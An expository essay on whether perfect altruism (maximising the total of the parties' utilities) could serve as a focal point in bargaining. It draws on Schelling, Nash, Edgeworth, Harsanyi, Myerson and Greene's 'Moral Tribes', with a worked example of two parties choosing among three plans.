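# Perfect altruism as a focal point in bargaining between agents with different values

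## Bargaining, focal points and perfect altruism

People, firms and governments that want different things can often all gain from an agreement, but usually several agreements would benefit them all, and each party has its own favourite. Bargaining theory, a part of game theory, studies how they choose. They may settle on the option a perfect altruist would pick. A perfect altruist counts every party's interests equally, including his own, and picks the option with the greatest total benefit.

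Perfect altruism is familiar as a moral claim about how people ought to choose. In bargaining, it can also be a claim about what the parties expect of one another. Parties who care nothing for one another may still choose the altruist's option because each expects the others to choose it. An option chosen for that reason is called a focal point, or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

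### Why parties who would all gain can fail to agree

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, looked at the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and the owner would sell it for as little as $16,000. Both prefer any price in between to no sale, so either can press for a better one, and Schelling wrote that "there is no resting place." At $18,000, the buyer can hold out for $17,000 because he knows the owner would rather accept that than lose the sale, and the owner can hold out for $19,000 for the same reason. Each will give way only if he thinks the other will not, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to expect.

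A party can try to end this by binding itself to a position. Schelling's buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him, so he really would refuse to go higher, and the owner can only accept the offer or reject it. But if the owner has already bound himself to $19,000, there is no sale, although both men wanted one. Schelling pictured the two commitments as letters that cross in the post, each binding once signed but unknown to the other side until it arrives.

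Misjudging the other side's limit can do the same damage. Union officials who convince their members that the firm could pay a wage of $2 can no longer settle for less. If the firm cannot pay that much, the officials can no longer prevent a strike.

### The bargaining problem

The standard model of such situations goes back to the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes each possible agreement by two numbers, its utility to each party. Utility measures how strongly a party prefers something, scaled so that the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) gives the compact definition that theorists still use. A bargaining problem consists of a set of feasible utility pairs and a disagreement point, which is the utility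 pair the parties get if they reach no agreement.

Nash allowed the parties to agree on a lottery between plans as well as on a definite plan. If they can choose plan X or plan Y, they can also toss a coin to decide, and each party values the coin toss halfway between X and Y. On a graph of the parties' utilities, lotteries fill in the straight line between any two plans, so the set of possible agreements has no gaps or dents.

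Some of these agreements are wasteful, because another would make one party better off without making the other worse off. The remaining agreements form the Pareto frontier. Rational parties have reason to look for an agreement on the frontier, but that does not settle which one, and any move along the frontier that benefits one party leaves the other worse off. A bargaining rule, or solution, is a method for picking one point on the frontier.

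### Focal points

Schelling himself asked what draws people's expectations together. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960), he reports puzzles that he tried on students and others. In the best known, the respondent has to meet another person in New York City on a given day, but the two have not agreed on a place or time and cannot communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

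Grand Central works as a meeting place if each person thinks of it and expects the other to think of it too, even if it isn't the best place to wait. Schelling found that such a point must usually be prominent, and that being the only one of its kind helps greatly. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who went to a crossroads each picked a different one. Prominence also depends on the people involved. Aaron Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005) records why Grand Central was such a common answer in the 1950s. Students at New England's single-sex colleges met their dates in New York, and their trains all ran to Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer.

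The two people in New York don't mind where they meet, but parties to a bargain want different things, so a focal point will favour one of them. Schelling added this conflict to his puzzles. In one, players A and B each name heads or tails without communicating. If both say heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2; if both say tails, the prizes are reversed; if they differ, neither gets anything. Sixteen of 22 A's said heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, although B gets less from matching on heads. Heads was still the better choice for the B's, because against those A's it earned them about $1.45 on average, while tails earned about $0.82. Schelling called his sample unscientific, and it was small, but it shows how a party can accept the less favourable of two agreements out of self-interest alone.

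Schelling thought that focal points keep much of their influence even when the parties can talk and have no need to guess, because talking does not by itself give them a place to stop conceding. A negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but if he comes down to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. Whoever makes a concession needs an obvious place to stop, with some answer, even a weak one, to the question "If not here, where?"

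A principle can be a focal point. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a tax of $25 without communicating, and faced a heavy penalty if their offers fell short. Most of them divided it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most went back to an even split. The proportional rule was a focal point only when income was the only personal detail given. An impartial rule for choosing among agreements could fail in the same way, because it also needs figures, and the parties would have to see the same ones.

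Schelling also suggested that much of the force of a "fair" result in negotiation comes from its power to focus attention. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, showed how this can work for people who don't care about being just. Two players each decide whether to claim an asset worth 99. If only one claims it, that player gets it. If both do, they fight and each loses 1. If shared custom gives the asset to the first player, the second expects him to claim it and does best to leave it alone, since she would otherwise lose 1. The custom changes her behavior even though her preferences stay the same. Myerson, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, adds that theories of cooperative bargaining can be read as theories of how players identify a focal outcome from its payoff to each of them.

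On that reading, the greatest total is one possible focal point among several. In *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) distinguish cues in the labels of the options, such as "heads", from cues in the payoffs, such as an equal division or the greatest total payoff. They warn that payoff cues are hard to study because people who choose an equal or high-total division may like it regardless of what they expect the other player to choose.

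### What "perfectly altruistic" means

The phrase "perfect altruism" has a precise use in economics. *The Value of Limited Altruism*, a discussion paper by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1998), considers a group whose actions affect itself and other groups. The group ranks its options by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. It is self-interested if it gives the other groups zero weight. Its altruism is limited if it gives at least some of them positive weight, but each of them less than itself. It is perfectly altruistic if all the weights are equal, so that it maximises the unweighted sum.

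One result is that with only two groups, giving more weight to the other group's interests never lowers the total. With three or more, a group that cares somewhat about others may bring about a lower total than one that cares only about itself, so partial altruism is not always a safe approximation to perfect altruism. Equal weight also has an advantage of the kind Schelling described. A weight of 0.8 on other people's interests differs only by degree from 0.7 or 0.9, but a weight equal to one's own differs in kind from all of these, which gives a negotiator who is making concessions a clear place to stop.

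Maximizing the total can lead to an even split. When people divide a resource and each further unit is worth less to them than the last, the total is greatest when the last unit is worth the same to everyone. For two people with the same tastes, this means equal shares. But if every dollar is worth the same to both, all divisions of $100 have the same total, and the altruist has no reason to prefer any of them. Yet when Schelling's respondents faced this division, 36 of 40 claimed $50.

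Blackorby and colleagues study a group that decides alone, and they do not consider strategic behaviour. A bargain has at least two deciders, so the perfectly altruistic procedure, as a candidate focal point, is one that all the parties would use. Each party would give equal weight to every party's interests, including its own, and pick the option with the greatest total.

"Interests" here can mean well-being or preferences. Blackorby and colleagues mean well-being, or how well each person's life goes, while Nash's utilities express the bargainers' preferences or tastes, whatever these are about. The two readings differ when someone cares about something that doesn't affect his own life. Suppose Ben wants a distant forest to survive, though he will never see it and its survival won't make his life go any better. An altruist who adds up welfare gives the forest no weight on Ben's account,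 while one who adds up the satisfaction of what the parties value gives it as much weight as Ben's concern for it deserves.

When parties' values differ, the welfare reading suits those who think only well-being counts and requires everyone else to set aside part of their values. The other reading includes every party's values in the sum, even those about forests, but the strength of Ben's concern must then be measured on the same scale as Ann's. Both readings depend on interpersonal comparison, a judgement of how much one party's gain counts against another's. Blackorby and colleagues point out that a sum of utilities makes sense only if a unit for one person is comparable with a unit for another.

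### Three plans for Ann and Ben

A small example shows how the altruist's answer differs from the alternatives. Ann and Ben must choose among three plans, P, Q and R, or a lottery over them. P is worth 10 to Ann and 0 to Ben, Q is worth 6 and 3, and R is worth 0 and 4. If they disagree, both get 0. We assume for now that a point for Ann counts the same as a point for Ben.

The **total rule**, or utilitarian rule, picks the agreement with the greatest sum of utilities. The sums are 10 for P, 9 for Q and 4 for R, so it picks P. No lottery has a greater sum, because the sum for a lottery is an average of the sums for its plans.

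The **Nash rule** picks the agreement with the greatest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Q has a product of 18, while P and R have products of 0 because each gives one party no gain. Lotteries between Q and either of the others also have products below 18, so the rule picks Q. Nash derived the product from a short list of conditions that a reasonable solution should meet.

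Under the **equal-gains rule**, or egalitarian solution, both parties gain the same amount, and that amount is as large as possible. None of the three plans gives Ann and Ben equal gains, but a lottery between Q and R can. If Q has a probability of 4/7 and R has a probability of 3/7, Ann expects 6 × 4/7 and Ben expects 3 × 4/7 + 4 × 3/7. Both equal 24/7, or about 3.43.

The **Kalai–Smorodinsky rule** makes each party's gain proportional to the most that party could hope for. Ann's best is 10 and Ben's is 4, so Ben should gain 0.4 for every 1 that Ann gains. The point on the frontier with that ratio lies between Q and P, at about 6.52 for Ann and 2.61 for Ben.

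| Rule | Agreement | Ann | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | P | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Nash | Q | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Equal-gains | Q with chance 4/7, R with 3/7 | 3.43 | 3.43 | 6.86 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Q with chance 20/23, P with 3/23 | 6.52 | 2.61 | 9.13 |

The Nash rule's total here is one point below the maximum, and the equal-gains rule's is more than three points below. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves a general version of this pattern, in which the Nash rule is a compromise between the equal-gains rule and the rule that maximizes the total, and is closer to the latter.

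In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small goods, and Nash's solution gives Bill's ball to Jack, though it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If their units were comparable, the total rule would leave the ball with Bill, who values it more. The Nash rule gives it to Jack because he gains less from the trade, and adding a point to the smaller gain raises the product more than adding a point to the larger one.

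If Ben cares only for himself, he prefers R. He prefers Q once he gives Ann's points more than one sixth of the weight of his own, and P only once he gives them more than three quarters. Ann prefers P even if she cares only for herself, and she would still choose it if she counted Ben's points as fully as her own.

P also leaves Ben with only what he would get by walking away. If P gave him half a point less, the sum would be 9.5, and the total rule would still choose P over Q. According to Tobias Baumann's *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), theorists do not usually count the greatest sum as a bargaining solution because it can leave a party worse off than no agreement would.

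Would the greatest total stand out to Ann and Ben when Q and an equal split are also possible focal points? Is it neutral between Ann and Ben, given that changing the units of Ben's utility could change which plan has the greatest total? If each calculated the totals alone, using separate estimates of what the plans are worth, would they arrive at the same plan? And if both arrived at P, why would Ben keep to it?

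## Why deadlocked or uncertain parties might choose the greatest total

The idea that the greatest total could end a deadlock is much older than the theory of focal points. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth argued in *Mathematical Psychics* that self-interested parties who cannot agree on terms might all accept the terms with the greatest combined utility. In the 1950s Harsanyi gave two more arguments for adding up utilities, one about a person who doesn't know who he will be and the other about groups that respect unanimous preferences.

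### Edgeworth's arbitration argument

Edgeworth held that competition fixes the terms of a trade only when there are many traders with finely divisible goods. An employer and a single union could settle on any deal along the Pareto frontier, which Edgeworth called the contract curve. He saw the same indeterminacy in political dealings between nations and between classes, and he expected a general demand for a "principle of arbitration".

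Edgeworth did not think appeals to justice could meet this demand, because most were too vague. One writer on cooperatives wanted the workers to take the net product and pay their manager a salary, and Edgeworth asked why that was fairer than any other division. A rule of equal shares is definite, but equal shares may not lie on the contract curve. If they don't, both sides prefer some other deal and will move to it. The deal with the greatest total is always on the curve, since any change that helped one side without harming the other would raise the total.

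Suppose the two sides have learned from experience roughly where the curve lies. They rank the deals on it in opposite orders, and neither side can get its way. Each may then think it has "about as good a chance of one of the arrangements as another". Edgeworth argued that, rather than settle the matter by something like a coin toss, both may accept the certainty of one arrangement with "certain distinguishing features", the utilitarian one. In his view, it stands out because it satisfies the parties' sense of justice and whatever sympathy they have for one another.

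This is close to Schelling's account of focal points, in that the parties take the option that stands out because nothing else decides between the options. Edgeworth's argument also requires both parties to prefer the certain deal to the gamble, which can fail, as the three-plan example shows. An equal chance of P, Q and R is worth about 5.33 to Ann and 2.33 to Ben. Both would prefer Q, which is worth 6 to Ann and 3 to Ben. But the total rule picks P, which is worth nothing to Ben, so he would rather keep the gamble. An equal chance of only their favourites, P and R, is worth 5 to Ann and 2 to Ben, so both would still prefer Q and Ben would still refuse P.

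The greatest total is never below the average total of the deals in the gamble, so at least one party does no worse by accepting it than by gambling, but the other might. If P had been worth 8 to Ann instead of 10, Q would have had the greatest total, and both would have preferred it to an equal chance of the three plans. Edgeworth's argument therefore supports a deal in the middle of the range, and it supports the greatest total only when that deal is also in the middle. Ann could make P acceptable to Ben if she could transfer points to him one for one, but then, as with the division of $100, every split would have the same total.

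Edgeworth allowed that the parties might "split the difference" and meet near the central point of the curve. He thought this point would probably be closer than the extremes to the utilitarian point, where the total is greatest. He also took the idea of a mean to be a rudimentary form of justice that discussion would develop into the utilitarian kind. The claim about distance is plausible when two similar people share something that each values less as he gets more of it. It is false for Ann and Ben because P is itself an extreme.

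Edgeworth also did not think that the greatest total requires equality. He thought a person who gets more pleasure from the same means should receive more of them, and he suggested that an employer might have a greater capacity for pleasure than a worker. A worker in a deadlock with his employer has a reason to dispute that suggestion, since it would justify giving the employer a larger share.

In a footnote, Edgeworth considered parties who each try to maximise their own utility plus some fraction of the other's. As these fractions grow, the contract curve shrinks towards the utilitarian point. With Ann and Ben, R drops off the curve once Ben cares enough about Ann to prefer Q, and only P is left once he cares enough to prefer P. Sympathy can bring the parties to the greatest total, but here Ben must already be more than three quarters of the way to perfect altruism.

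Edgeworth hoped that weaker sympathy might be enough. The two self-interests oppose each other along the curve, and he compared sympathy to a faint magnetic force that becomes noticeable once the earth's magnetism is cancelled out. The comparison is doubtful because the two self-interests cancel only when someone adds them together, and Ben still feels his full loss when he considers giving up Q for P.

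Edgeworth claimed to offer only a general direction. *Determinacy Restored*, HET Website's account of the economic debate that followed, quotes the economist Peter Newman as saying that the step from a range of deals to the utilitarian one "cannot be judged a success".

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Edgeworth's bargainers know who they are but not which deal they will get. In a 1953 paper, Harsanyi imagined someone who doesn't even know who he is. If a poor man recommends a distribution of income that favours the poor, nobody can tell whether he is being impartial, but if he doesn't know whether he is rich or poor, he has no interest of his own to favour. Harsanyi treated this ignorance as a lottery in which the chooser has an equal chance of being each member of society. Later writers call such a thought experiment a veil of ignorance.

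Someone with an equal chance of being Ann or Ben expects 5 points from P (10 as Ann, 0 as Ben), 4.5 from Q and 2 from R, so she picks P. Her expected utility is the average of the two people's utilities, and when the number of people is fixed, the option with the highest average also has the greatest total.

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, give the full theorem, which Harsanyi stated only in 1977. The observer compares prospects such as "living under plan P with Ben's preferences", and lotteries over them. The theorem has these premises:

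- The observer's preferences over such lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility, which are the conditions under which a person values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. Each individual's preferences over ordinary lotteries obey them too.
- Society should prefer one option to another exactly when the observer prefers an equal chance of being anyone under the first to an equal chance of being anyone under the second.
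- When the observer imagines having Ben's preferences, he ranks the options as Ben does, and likewise for everyone else.

It follows that the social value of any lottery p over options is

W(p) = (1/n)(U₁(p) + … + Uₙ(p)),

where n is the number of people and Uᵢ is a utility function for person i.

The philosopher John Rawls drew a different conclusion from a similar thought experiment. He denied that ignorance gives the chooser any reason to assign equal chances, or even to use probabilities. His chooser picks the option whose worst position is best. Among the three plans, the chooser would pick Q, which leaves the worse-off person with 3 points.

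*Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (Daskal 2015) traces the disagreement to continuity, one of the expected-utility axioms. Under continuity, if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good for them as Y. Someone violates this axiom if they would not accept even the smallest risk of losing a basic liberty for a higher income. If getting nothing would be a catastrophe of that kind for Ben, a chooser who rejects continuity could refuse P no matter how much it was worth to Ann.

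Other objections concern the observer himself. Mongin and Pivato ask who is making the judgement once the observer has set aside all his own preferences. They also doubt that anyone can take on all of another person's preferences. Alice can adopt some of Cleopatra's outlook, or some of Shakespeare's, but presumably not all of either. And if observers may assign their own probabilities to being each person, there will be as many impartial rankings as sets of probabilities, with no agreed way to choose among them.

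An observer can also be more cautious about who he will be than about what will happen to him. In a version by Simon Grant and colleagues that Mongin and Pivato describe, the observer transforms each utility before adding them up. If the transformation is the square root, P scores about 3.16, Q about 4.18 and R 2, so he picks Q.

A moral philosopher can argue that one of these observers is the right one, but an observer can serve as a focal point only if each party expects the others to imagine the same one. Also, the observer accepts P for the chance of being Ann, whereas the actual Ben knows that he is Ben. He may conclude from the thought experiment that P is impartial, but it gives him no self-interested reason to accept P.

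### Groups that respect unanimity

Harsanyi's other argument does without the imagined observer. When Harsanyi (1955) published *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, critics had discredited the idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable, comparable utilities. The economist Abram Bergson had recommended replacing the sum with a function of any form, which each person would choose according to his own ethical judgements. Harsanyi showed that a few widely accepted conditions bring back the sum, although it is a weighted one. His premises are these:

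- Each person's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility.
- The group's preferences over the same lotteries obey them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group. If at least one person prefers the first option and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

The conclusion is that the group's value for any lottery p has the form

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

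where a₁ to aₙ are positive weights and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

The example of Ann and Ben shows why. Set the group's value for no agreement at 0. Compare an even chance of Q or no agreement with a lottery that gives P with probability 0.3, R with probability 0.375, and no agreement otherwise. Either lottery is worth 3 to Ann and 1.5 to Ben. Since both people are indifferent, the group must be indifferent as well. The group also values lotteries at the average of their prizes, so half of its value for Q equals 0.3 times its value for P plus 0.375 times its value for R. Doubling gives

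W(Q) = 0.6 × W(P) + 0.75 × W(R).

P is worth 10 to Ann and nothing to Ben, so we can write the group's value for P as 10a, where a is the group's value for each point Ann gets. Similarly, its value for R is 4b, where b is the group's value for each point Ben gets. Q is worth 6 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and the equation gives the group's value for it as 6a + 3b. Both weights are positive, because Ann prefers P to no agreement while Ben is indifferent, and Ben prefers R to no agreement while Ann is indifferent.

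The general proof has the same structure. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, then the group's value for a lottery can depend only on the individuals' utilities for it. Mixing two lotteries averages those utilities, and it must also average the group's values. Any function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

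The theorem does not determine the weights. If Ann's points have a weight of 1, the group picks P when the weight on Ben's points is below 4/3, Q when it is between 4/3 and 6, and R when it is above 6, so all three plans are consistent with Harsanyi's premises. Harsanyi acknowledged in 1955 that the weights need not be equal and that different observers could choose different ones. He later proposed choosing the individuals' utility scales so that the weights are equal. This is always possible, because the size of a unit on each scale is arbitrary, but Mongin and Pivato point out that none of the theorem's assumptions justifies it. Getting from a weighted sum to perfect altruism requires an interpersonal comparison or some fixed convention, such as rescaling each party's utilities to run from zero to one before adding them, as in Pivato (2007), *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian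 Bargaining Solution*.

This is still some progress for deadlocked parties. If Ann and Ben accept the premises, they disagree only about a single number, the weight of a point for Ben relative to a point for Ann. But each can see which plan a given number leads to, so they can argue about the number as hard as about the plans.

They may also doubt that their joint preferences should obey the axioms of expected utility. Under those axioms, a coin toss between P and R has a value halfway between the two, so the group can never prefer the toss to both plans. A group that follows the Nash rule does prefer it, because the toss is worth 5 to Ann and 2 to Ben, a product of 10, while P and R each have a product of 0. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that an impartial group may have good reason for such a preference, because tossing a coin gives each person a chance. If P and R were the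 only plans and the weights made them equally good, then by Harsanyi's premises the group would be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving Ann her favourite, and Ben could fairly object to that.

### Whether the sum measures welfare

Even with the right weights, a sum of these utilities may not be a sum of anything a utilitarian cares about. The economist Amartya Sen raised this objection, and Weymark (1991) took it up in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorems come from choices between lotteries. When Ann values Q at 6 and P at 10, she is indifferent between Q for certain and a 60 per cent chance of P with no agreement otherwise. Q might do her 60 per cent as much good as P, or it might do her 80 per cent as much good and she likes to gamble. In the second case, if P does her 10 units of good and Ben's points measure his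 welfare correctly, Q does 11 units of good in all and P does 10, but the sum of utilities would pick P.

Mongin and Pivato explain the technical reason. If every lottery has positive utility, cubing all the numbers leaves the lotteries in the same order. The cubed numbers therefore represent Ann's preferences just as accurately, although a lottery's value is no longer the average of its prizes' values. We cannot tell from her preferences alone which of these scales, if any, measures how much good an outcome does her or how strongly she wants it, so moving from welfare to preferences doesn't avoid the objection.

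Harsanyi thought that the risks people will run for something show how much it matters to them. Hilary Greaves defends him on different grounds in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, people used words such as "well-being" to rank outcomes as better or worse for someone, but their usage did not determine a single numerical scale. On her account, Harsanyi gave a vague term a precise meaning and then asked whether utilitarianism, understood in that way, was true. She concludes that he did not confuse well-being with some other quantity, and she calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup".

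Mongin and Pivato agree with critics that the axioms do not show that these utilities measure welfare, but they deny that this shows the utilities don't measure it. Further axioms could connect the utilities to welfare, and one would have to judge each set of axioms on its merits.

Greaves's reply works better for a focal point than for a moral theory. Ann and Ben need a scale they can both use, and they can at least observe each other's choices between lotteries. If Ann's welfare differs from what her choices suggest, Ben has little way to check. But Greaves deals only with measurement within one person's life, so her defence does not help them decide how much a point for Ben should count relative to a point for Ann.

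### Settling before or after the uncertainty is resolved

Unlike Harsanyi's observer, who faces an imaginary lottery, bargainers are often really uncertain about how their interests will turn out. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, showed another way that such uncertainty singles out the total rule. He asked whether a rule gives the same result if the parties apply it before the uncertainty is resolved or after.

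Suppose a coin toss will decide which problem Ann and Ben face. On heads, they face the usual three plans. On tails, they face the same plans with their positions reversed, so the plan with the greatest total gives Ben 10 and Ann nothing. They can wait for the toss and apply a rule to the problem they get, or they can apply the rule to their expected utilities beforehand and agree on what to do in each case. Because the two problems mirror each other, Ann and Ben expect the same amount.

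| Rule | Expected by each if they settle afterwards | Expected by each if they settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 | 5 |
| Nash | 4.5 | 5 |
| Equal-gains | 3.43 | 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4.57 | 5 |

Before the toss, all four rules give Ann 10 on heads and Ben 10 on tails. After it, only the total rule still does. The total rule is consistent because the greatest expected total is always the average of the greatest totals in the separate cases. Myerson proved the converse, that a rule must be utilitarian if it always picks an efficient agreement and always gives the same result before and after the outcome is known. This doesn't determine the weights either, since a rule that counts Ben's points double passes the same test.

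Myerson also considered a weaker requirement, that no party should ever expect to do worse by settling early. He combined it with efficiency and the condition that removing options the parties would not have chosen does not change their choice. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy all three.

The Nash rule is not among them. Suppose heads still brings the three plans, but tails now brings only one possible deal, worth 30 to Ann and 1 to Ben. If they wait for the toss, the Nash rule picks Q on heads, and the average result is 18 for Ann and 2 for Ben. If they settle beforehand, the product of their expected gains is greatest with R on heads, because Ann already expects a large gain from tails. The averages are then 15 for Ann and 2.5 for Ben. Ann therefore wants to wait and Ben wants to settle now, so they must first bargain over the timing.

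Real uncertainty also gives Ben a reason to accept P that he lacked in Edgeworth's deadlock. In the mirrored example, he would agree before the toss to take nothing on heads because he gets 10 on tails. But the odds have to be fairly even. If he and Ann would otherwise wait and apply the Nash rule, Ann gains by committing to the total rule only if the probability of heads is above 3/7, and Ben gains only if it is below 4/7, so both gain only between roughly 43 and 57 per cent. They must also agree on the odds, since Mongin and Pivato show that Harsanyi's unanimity theorem breaks down when people assign different probabilities. If the coin lands heads, Ben has nothing and would gain by reopening the deal.

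## Happiness as a common measure between moral communities

Ann and Ben cannot add up their utilities until they agree how to weigh a point of Ben's utility against a point of Ann's, which Harsanyi's premises don't settle. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), the psychologist Joshua Greene proposes happiness as a "common currency", which he thinks people can share even when their moral values conflict. He argues that groups with different moralities should settle their disputes by asking which option would produce the most happiness, with everyone's happiness counting equally.

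Edgeworth's employer and union both want more of the same thing. Greene's groups are harder to reconcile because they disagree about what is right, so each may think that giving way would be wrong as well as against its interests.

### From a shared pasture to rival moralities

Greene starts from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons". Herders share a pasture, and each gains by adding an animal, because he keeps the money from selling it while all the herders share the loss of grass. If they all keep adding animals, the grass runs out and the herds die. Greene thinks morality evolved to solve problems of this kind. People who feel guilty about taking too much, and despise others who do, will hold back without working out whether they benefit from it.

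In a 2013 talk at the Carnegie Council, Greene described an experiment he ran with David Rand and Martin Nowak. Four players each got $10, which they could keep or put into a pool that the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each dollar in the pool returned 50 cents to the player who gave it and $2 to the group. Players who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than players who had to take their time. Greene infers that many people's first impulse is to cooperate. People who distrust those they deal with every day did not show this pattern.

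The same feelings can set one group against another. Greene imagines tribes living around a forest. One divides its land into private plots, another owns its herd in common, and they have different gods and different rules about revenge. When the forest burns down and grass grows in its place, they all move in, and each regards its own rules as common sense. Greene calls the resulting conflict the tragedy of commonsense morality.

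Real groups differ in similar ways. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran a repeated version of the pool game in cities around the world and let players pay to punish one another. Contributions started and stayed high in Boston and Copenhagen, but started and stayed low in Athens and Muscat, where some players who gave little punished the ones who cooperated.

Greene concludes that such groups need a "metamorality", a standard for settling conflicts between moralities much as a morality settles conflicts between individuals.

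### Why happiness

In *Deep Pragmatism*, Greene (2013) compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are gut reactions, which work well on problems that people, their cultures or their ancestors have met many times. People with conflicting moralities have conflicting gut reactions, so Greene recommends manual mode, which is slow reasoning about consequences.

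The philosophers Steven Kraaijeveld and Hanno Sauer (2018), in *Metamorality without Moral Truth*, reconstruct his argument that this reasoning should aim at happiness:

1. If all else is equal, everyone prefers more happiness to less.
2. If all else is equal, people care about other people's happiness as well as their own.
3. So, if all else is equal, people prefer a greater total of happiness.
4. Without the words "if all else is equal", this is utilitarianism.

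Greene supports the first step by asking why people value other things. Honesty matters because dishonesty hurts people, perhaps by costing them money, and losing money matters because it limits what they can do or have. He thinks the answers always lead to someone's experience of happiness or suffering. The standard also has to be impartial, because one that favoured one tribe could not settle disputes between tribes.

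He says he is agnostic about whether there is any moral truth, and he denies that religion, pure reason or science gives people access to it without begging the question. He also does not expect his standard to feel right. In the Carnegie Council talk he called it "everybody's second moral language", which people speak less comfortably than their own but can all understand.

Greene's claim that happiness offers usable common ground is close to the claim that the greatest total happiness is a focal point. A focal point also depends on what people expect of one another, though. Greene gives each group a reason to understand the standard, but he does not show that each group expects the others to choose it.

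### Valuing happiness without giving it the last word

The fourth step does not follow from the other three. People who all prefer more happiness when nothing else is at stake may still disagree about how much happiness it takes to outweigh something else they value. Abortion, which Greene uses as an example in Harvard University's *‘Deep pragmatism’ as a moral engine*, illustrates this. He proposes setting aside the right to choose and the right to life and asking what would happen if the law banned abortion. Would there be more happily adopted babies, or more babies whose parents couldn't care for them? Would there be fewer abortions, or just as many in secret?

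A woman who opposes abortion because she thinks it kills someone with a right to life may also want mothers and children to be happy. If two laws protected the fetus equally well, she would choose the one that made people happier. But if research showed that legal abortion leads to more happiness overall, she could accept the finding and still oppose abortion, just as most people would oppose killing a newborn to make others happier. Likewise, a supporter of legal abortion could accept that a ban would produce more happiness and still deny that the state may force a woman to continue a pregnancy.

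Let h be the total happiness under a law, and let r be how well the law respects the right. Someone who ranks laws by h + kr gives the right a weight of k. Whatever k is, she prefers the law with the higher h if r is the same for both, so she accepts Greene's premise. But her ranking depends on h alone in every case only if k is zero. If legal abortion scores 50 for happiness and 0 for the right to life, and a ban scores 45 and 1, she prefers the ban whenever k is above 5. If she thinks the right is absolute, she prefers the ban no matter how much happiness legal abortion would produce.

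The total also depends on whose happiness it includes, so even perfect altruists can disagree about what is good. Kraaijeveld and Sauer acknowledge that *Moral Tribes* does not settle whether "everyone" includes animals or future people. If the child who would be born counts, a ban may raise the total by adding lives, and the two sides are again arguing about whom to count.

Greene could reply that each side only has to accept happiness as the measure for disputes with people who don't share its other values, without believing that happiness matters most. He says that shared values need not be universal, and that someone too selfish to spare another person serious suffering is not part of the conversation. But the woman in the example isn't selfish. She has a reason to accept the measure if she expects it to favour her side often enough, or if she would rather lose this dispute than prolong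 the conflict. If she expects to lose on what she cares about most, she is in the same position as Ben when Ann proposes P.

Kraaijeveld and Sauer discuss the related objection that groups find meaning in their own beliefs and have little reason to trade that meaning for an abstract ideal of happiness. They answer that a source of meaning that only one group has cannot be common ground, and that any group can restate its values in terms of happiness and join the debate. They concede that the deepest conflicts tend to be over the values people are least willing to give up.

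Each side will also favour the figures that suit it. Greene expects this, but he thinks evidence can slowly show what makes people happier, while people arguing about rights only repeat their gut feelings. Kraaijeveld and Sauer ask whether groups would simply fight as hard about happiness as they had about their values. They suggest that people who have agreed to consider everyone's happiness should be more willing to compromise, though they acknowledge that this may be too optimistic. Their suggestion is most plausible where the two sides disagreed mainly about consequences from the start, as they might over a change to health insurance.

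### Other ways to be impartial

Groups could agree to be impartial and still refuse to maximise total happiness. In *You Can't Learn About Morality from Brain Scans*, a review of Greene's book, the philosopher Thomas Nagel objects that Greene treats impartiality and maximising happiness as the same thing. A system of rights is also impartial if it gives everyone the same sphere of freedom. Nagel also cites Rawls's complaint that utilitarians settle conflicts between people as if they were trade-offs within one person's life, so that small benefits to many can outweigh a severe harm to one. Rawls instead gives priority to the most urgent claims.

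Greene answers the first alternative by arguing that people can claim a right to whatever they feel strongly about, whereas they can in principle measure happiness. This reply does not work against Rawls, because a rule that favours the worst-off can use the same measurements. Ann and Ben could agree to measure everything in happiness and still disagree about whether to add it up, which favours P, or to protect the worse-off person, which favours Q.

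Nagel also doubts that Greene keeps to his agnosticism. Greene admits that he spends money on his own children that would do more good for starving ones, and says he would rather know he is a hypocrite than mistake human limitations for "ideal values". He asks readers whether they would create a species like ours or one whose members cared about everyone as much as themselves, and assumes they would choose the second. Nagel replies that no finding in psychology shows which values are ideal, and he sees no reason why the values of an imaginary species should be the standard for humans.

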